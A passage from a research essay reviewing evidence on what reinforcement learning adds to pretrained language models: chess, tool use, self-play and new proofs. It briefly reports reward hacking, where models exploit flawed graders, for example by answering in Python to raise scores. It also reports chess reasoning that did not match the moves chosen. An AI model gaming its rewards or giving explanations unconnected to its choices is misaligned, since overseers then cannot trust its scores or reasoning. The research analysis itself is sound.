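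The evidence for methods that can't be built from familiar parts is much weaker. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, but stayed near zero when the objects had to follow perfectly periodic paths, which call for a different kind of solution. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems built to test the same distinction, models also scored near zero where a new kind of strategy was needed, and they usually failed even to combine two well-practised skills. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that performance collapsed on synthetic problems outside the range used in training.

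Most of the models are small, from well under 100 million parameters to 14 billion, and the companies that build the largest models use far more reinforcement learning. The tasks are also unusual in that their designers made sure a short solution existed, the necessary parts were known, and a program could check the result. A mathematician looking for a proof can sometimes have a program check it, but has no assurance that a short proof exists or that the necessary parts are known.

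## Chess, tools, self-play and new proofs with pretrained models, 2025–2026

AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are hard to compare directly, because one learned board games and the other learned to solve written problems. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in settings much closer to those of the earlier systems, including chess, tool use and self-play.

### Chess puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on chess. The training set held 19,200 positions from online puzzles. For each position, the model received the board and a list of legal moves, wrote out some reasoning and chose a move.

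The researchers tried two rewards. One gave 1 point for the puzzle's solution and nothing for any other move. The other graded every move by the resulting chance of winning, as estimated by a separate network trained on 15 billion examples scored by the chess engine Stockfish. That network solves 95.4% of such puzzles by itself, so the graded reward passed on much of the engine's knowledge.

The graded reward usually worked better than the all-or-nothing reward, which failed completely with the smaller Qwen model and with Llama. But even the better runs levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of the test puzzles, while a chess model rated 1,800, roughly the level of a strong club player, solves 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues also trained two of the models to imitate 1,000 samples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models wrote more thorough analyses, but their accuracy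 levelled off in the same range, and Llama did worse than it had without this step.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned too little chess in pretraining. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. This test is strict, since one misplaced piece counts as a complete failure. Better evidence comes from a test in which the instruction-tuned versions picked the stronger of two moves only 52 to 54% of the time, little better than chance.

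Lack of chess knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because AlphaZero started with none. It made up for this with tens of millions of games, an opponent that improved along with it, and a search that found better moves than its network did alone. The language models trained on a fixed set of puzzles, with no opponent or search. Those 19,200 positions were not enough to replace the missing knowledge, but the results don't show what a language model could learn from reward with as much practice as AlphaZero had.

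In March 2026, *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* stated that nobody had yet shown reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to be effective in chess. The next month, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, reported much better results from teaching a model about chess first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 120 million tokens of chess material, including many positions paired with an engine's best move or line of play, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model beat gpt-oss-120b, a far larger reasoning model from OpenAI, on several of their chess tests.

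This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation. It is not a case of emergent chess skill, because the engine had demonstrated good moves.

The written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to how the model chose its moves. When Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained the model mainly to name the best move immediately, reinforcement learning then produced strong play, but the reasoning didn't match the moves. Training it instead on lines of four to six half-moves led to similar strength, steadier learning and reasoning that did match. Someone who read only the first model's explanations could easily have credited it with plans that had little to do with its play.

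### Chess with known training data

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to find out what reinforcement learning adds when researchers know everything in the pretraining data. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games from the website Lichess. The models' vocabulary had only 81 tokens, for things such as pieces and squares, so their training data included no written text about chess or any other subject.

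The models then learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, they trained on puzzles with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. None of the positions in the final test appeared in the training sets.

Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99). Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt but hardly changed the share that the larger models could solve within 16 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics.

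Because each puzzle has a known best move, the researchers could also see how training changed the probability of individual moves. The simplest form of sharpening would raise every probability to the same power:

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a)^α, with α > 1

For example, if three moves start at 60%, 30% and 10%, then α = 2 turns these into 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability, and the order never changes. This formula fitted the trained models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, and in other positions it made a wrong top move even more likely.

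Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as "nearly absent" before training and argue that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen. "Nearly absent" slightly overstates how rare they were, since a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Promoting such a move still counts as sharpening in the sense used here, although training evidently did something more selective than exaggerate the model's existing preferences.

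### Learning to use a code interpreter

The agents in hide-and-seek had to discover what boxes and ramps could do. But a language model that uses a code interpreter (a program that runs code) has already been trained on an enormous amount of human-written code.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math models a Python interpreter and rewarded them for correct answers to competition problems. Whenever a model finished a block of code, the system ran the code and inserted the output or error message into the text before the model continued. Within 100 training steps, the share of answers that contained code rose from 40% to 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about 14 points more than after reinforcement learning without the interpreter.

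The model's five published test scores average 56.1%, not the 62.1% printed in the paper, so its overall lead over Qwen's own tool-using version is about 9 points instead of 15.

Li and colleagues also give examples in which the model repairs code after an error message, or checks a result against a program and finds that the two disagree. They say these behaviours emerged "without explicit instruction". The reward depended only on the answer, but the prompt asked the model to combine reasoning "with programs", and 40% of its answers contained code at the start of training.

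### What pretraining on code had supplied

Qwen2.5-Math often wrote code to solve math problems, even without an interpreter to run it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter model 500 competition problems and found Python in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. When the researchers trained the model with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 90%, and accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

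A rise in code use like the one in *ToRL* can therefore happen even when the model has no tool and the reward carries no information. To show that the model was learning about the interpreter, researchers would need a control run with the interpreter and random rewards.

The cause of the gains from random rewards is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists the model's general strength as a third possible explanation, besides clipping and leaked test problems. There is strong evidence for leaked problems: given the first 60% of each problem in the same test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

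Experiments with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models offer better evidence that reward taught them something about the tool. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports that a model with an interpreter used code less early in training, when its code was often poor, and then more, until 89% of its answers contained code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that without an interpreter, correct rewards made Qwen2.5 write code less often, on both mathematics and logic puzzles.

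So with training, these models used code more when it was executed and less when it wasn't. The comparison is informal, because the studies used different prompts and training problems, but it separates fairly well what the models learned from pretraining, which was how to write Python, from what they learned from reward, which was when writing it was useful. On the logic puzzles, Llama almost never reasoned in code before or after training, which again suggests that reward mainly affects habits a model already has.

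The models learned to use the code interpreter in a rather simple way. *Agent RL Scaling Law* allowed up to 20 runs of code per answer, but more than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once. Still, a model trained with the interpreter averaged 31.0% on seven mathematics tests, while one trained without it averaged 22.7%, even though the second model could also run code during the tests.

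*ReTool* (2025) first showed its model examples of tool use, so tool use itself was not emergent there. Reinforcement learning then made the answers about 40% shorter and moved the code earlier in them.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that an interpreter removes the limit that Wu and colleagues described, under which reinforcement learning can only reweight what the base model might already write. Their proof imagines a problem whose solution includes m random-looking bits that a tool can compute exactly. A model without the tool has to guess them, so

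P(solution without tool) = P(solution with tool) × 2^(−m)

With 40 bits, its chance is about a trillion times smaller. They also argue that in practice a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in words would exceed any length limit.

Both arguments are sound, but they compare models with and without a tool, regardless of whether either has had reinforcement learning. An interpreter extends what a base model can do by just as much. To find out what reinforcement learning adds, researchers have to give the base model the interpreter too and let it make many attempts.

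### Self-play that starts from a pretrained model

Several projects have revived AlphaZero's idea of learning without outside examples and describe their methods as "data-free" or as using "zero data". In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model sets programming tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 3 into the output 7. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the code and checks the answer, so people don't have to supply solutions.

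The solver earns 1 point for a right answer. For setting a task, the model earns

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

where s is the share of attempts at the task that succeed. Tasks that are impossible or trivial therefore earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues say that the formula favours moderate difficulty, but it actually pays most for tasks that the solver can only just manage. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in four of eight earns 0.5.

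| Starting model | Programming, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model beat the best comparable model trained on human-made problems by 1.8 points overall. Mathematics scores rose most, although all the practice was in programming. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, so these gains should be interpreted cautiously. Llama's gains were much smaller.

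"Zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning phase. The algorithm requires a pretrained language model, which in this case had already learned Python from people's code. Zhao and colleagues also supplied one seed program, which returns its input, but they say the method works without it. The pretraining data clearly affected the results of self-play. A 7-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on code was 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics before self-play and 0.7 points ahead afterward.

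*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary requests, such as questions and writing tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the requests as the "challenger" and answered them as the "solver". A separate network graded the answers. Training rewarded the solver for raising the grade and the challenger for lowering it with harder requests.

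In a standard comparison against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained by self-play won 40.6% of the time, and the one trained by reinforcement learning on a set of existing requests won 40.9%. Kuba and colleagues count ties separately and put the original model's win rate against itself at one third, so both methods brought a modest improvement. Self-play did about as well without the existing requests, but it still relied on the text the original model was trained on, that model's earlier training in following instructions, and the training of the network that graded its answers.

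*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to AlphaZero in form, because its models play zero-sum games against themselves. The guarantee that makes human data unnecessary in such games also applies to these models. But a language model that finds a good strategy in a familiar game may have learned it from pretraining text, so the guarantee doesn't show where the strategy came from.

Self-play with language models can also stall or deteriorate. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answers, and warns that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output risks "model collapse", a gradual loss of quality and variety. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that found that long self-play runs plateaued because the side setting the problems had learned to exploit its reward.

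### Self-play from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built a real counterpart to AlphaZero among models that predict text, because theirs starts from random weights. A "generator" network writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A computer runs them, and a "learner" network practises predicting their output, one byte at a time. Neither network trains on anything people have written or recorded.

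The hard part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was difficult to predict, but random bytes are as difficult as possible and teach the learner nothing. A similar flaw had stranded an agent beside animated water in *Pokémon Red*. They settled on

r = | g · PΔ |

Here g is the direction in which the output would push the learner's weights, Δ is how those weights have changed over the latter half of training so far, and P is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. A program earns a high reward if its output would push the weights a lot in a direction they have already been moving. Random bytes earn little because they push the weights in unrelated directions, and familiar patterns earn little because they barely change the weights.

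The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, speech and music, without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved smoothly with the amount of computing used in self-play. A learner trained on programs drawn from a fixed random distribution improved much more slowly, so choosing the programs adaptively mattered. The generator also produced number sequences that mathematicians already knew. These are emergent by the definition used here, since the networks had no human data and a program can compute the reward without recognising a famous sequence.

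Cowsik and colleagues used human data only to choose some training settings, such as the learning rate, by checking predictions on web text and DNA. The larger limitation is that the tests mostly measure how well the learner predicts the next byte. The learner can't answer a question in English because it was never trained on English. The models that solve olympiad problems all started from human text, and nobody has shown that self-play from random weights can replace that text.

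### Exploited scoring

Language models trained by reward exploit flawed scoring, as the CoastRunners boat did. In some of Kuba and colleagues' runs, the solver began to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this helped, because the grading network scored such answers highly. The team fixed this by adding a second score for the quality of the exchange.

The boat could only have learned its exploit by practising the game. A language model has also read about students who cheat, companies that game their targets and programs that trick their tests. When it exploits a scoring error, it may have found the trick by chance or drawn on such text, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. In the Python case, the model knew the language from pretraining but probably had to learn this grader's weakness from its rewards.

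*Checking the Checkers* reports that whether a model finds a scoring error depends on its existing habits, since it can't exploit an error that its answers never trigger. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to exploit the scoring even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did. This difference points to pretraining as a cause, though not necessarily to text about cheating, since the Qwen models may have produced a wider range of answers.

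### New proofs

A model that produces the first proof of an open problem can't have copied the whole proof from its training data, though it may have copied parts of it.

A proof of a new theorem can consist entirely of known techniques in a new arrangement, like the merged steps in the rewriting experiments. The computer-checked version, written in the proof language Lean, makes each step explicit but doesn't record where the model got the idea of combining the steps.

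A finished proof also can't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and search each contributed. DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero by also testing the network without it. To run a similar test for a new theorem, researchers would give the base model the same computing time and proof checker, and then give the trained model only a few attempts. Outsiders can't run this test on an unreleased model.

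### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed an experiment that would limit a model's training data instead of searching it. According to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), the model would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then try to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

Many of the parts of general relativity were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had already linked gravity to acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. A model that derived general relativity would therefore have combined existing parts, as Einstein did, and few people would hesitate to call the result a discovery.

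The date limit would have to be strict, because a modern introduction to an old book, or a misdated document, could reveal the answer. A researcher could also reveal it by asking the model about curved spacetime. If the researchers rewarded the model for matching Einstein's equations, they would be rewarding the theory itself. They could instead reward accurate predictions of measurements made before 1912, but many wrong theories can be adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit.

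Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a model could fail the test simply for lack of training text. Far less text survives from before 1912 than a modern language model trains on, and in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with less pretraining reached lower scores and improved more slowly under reinforcement learning.
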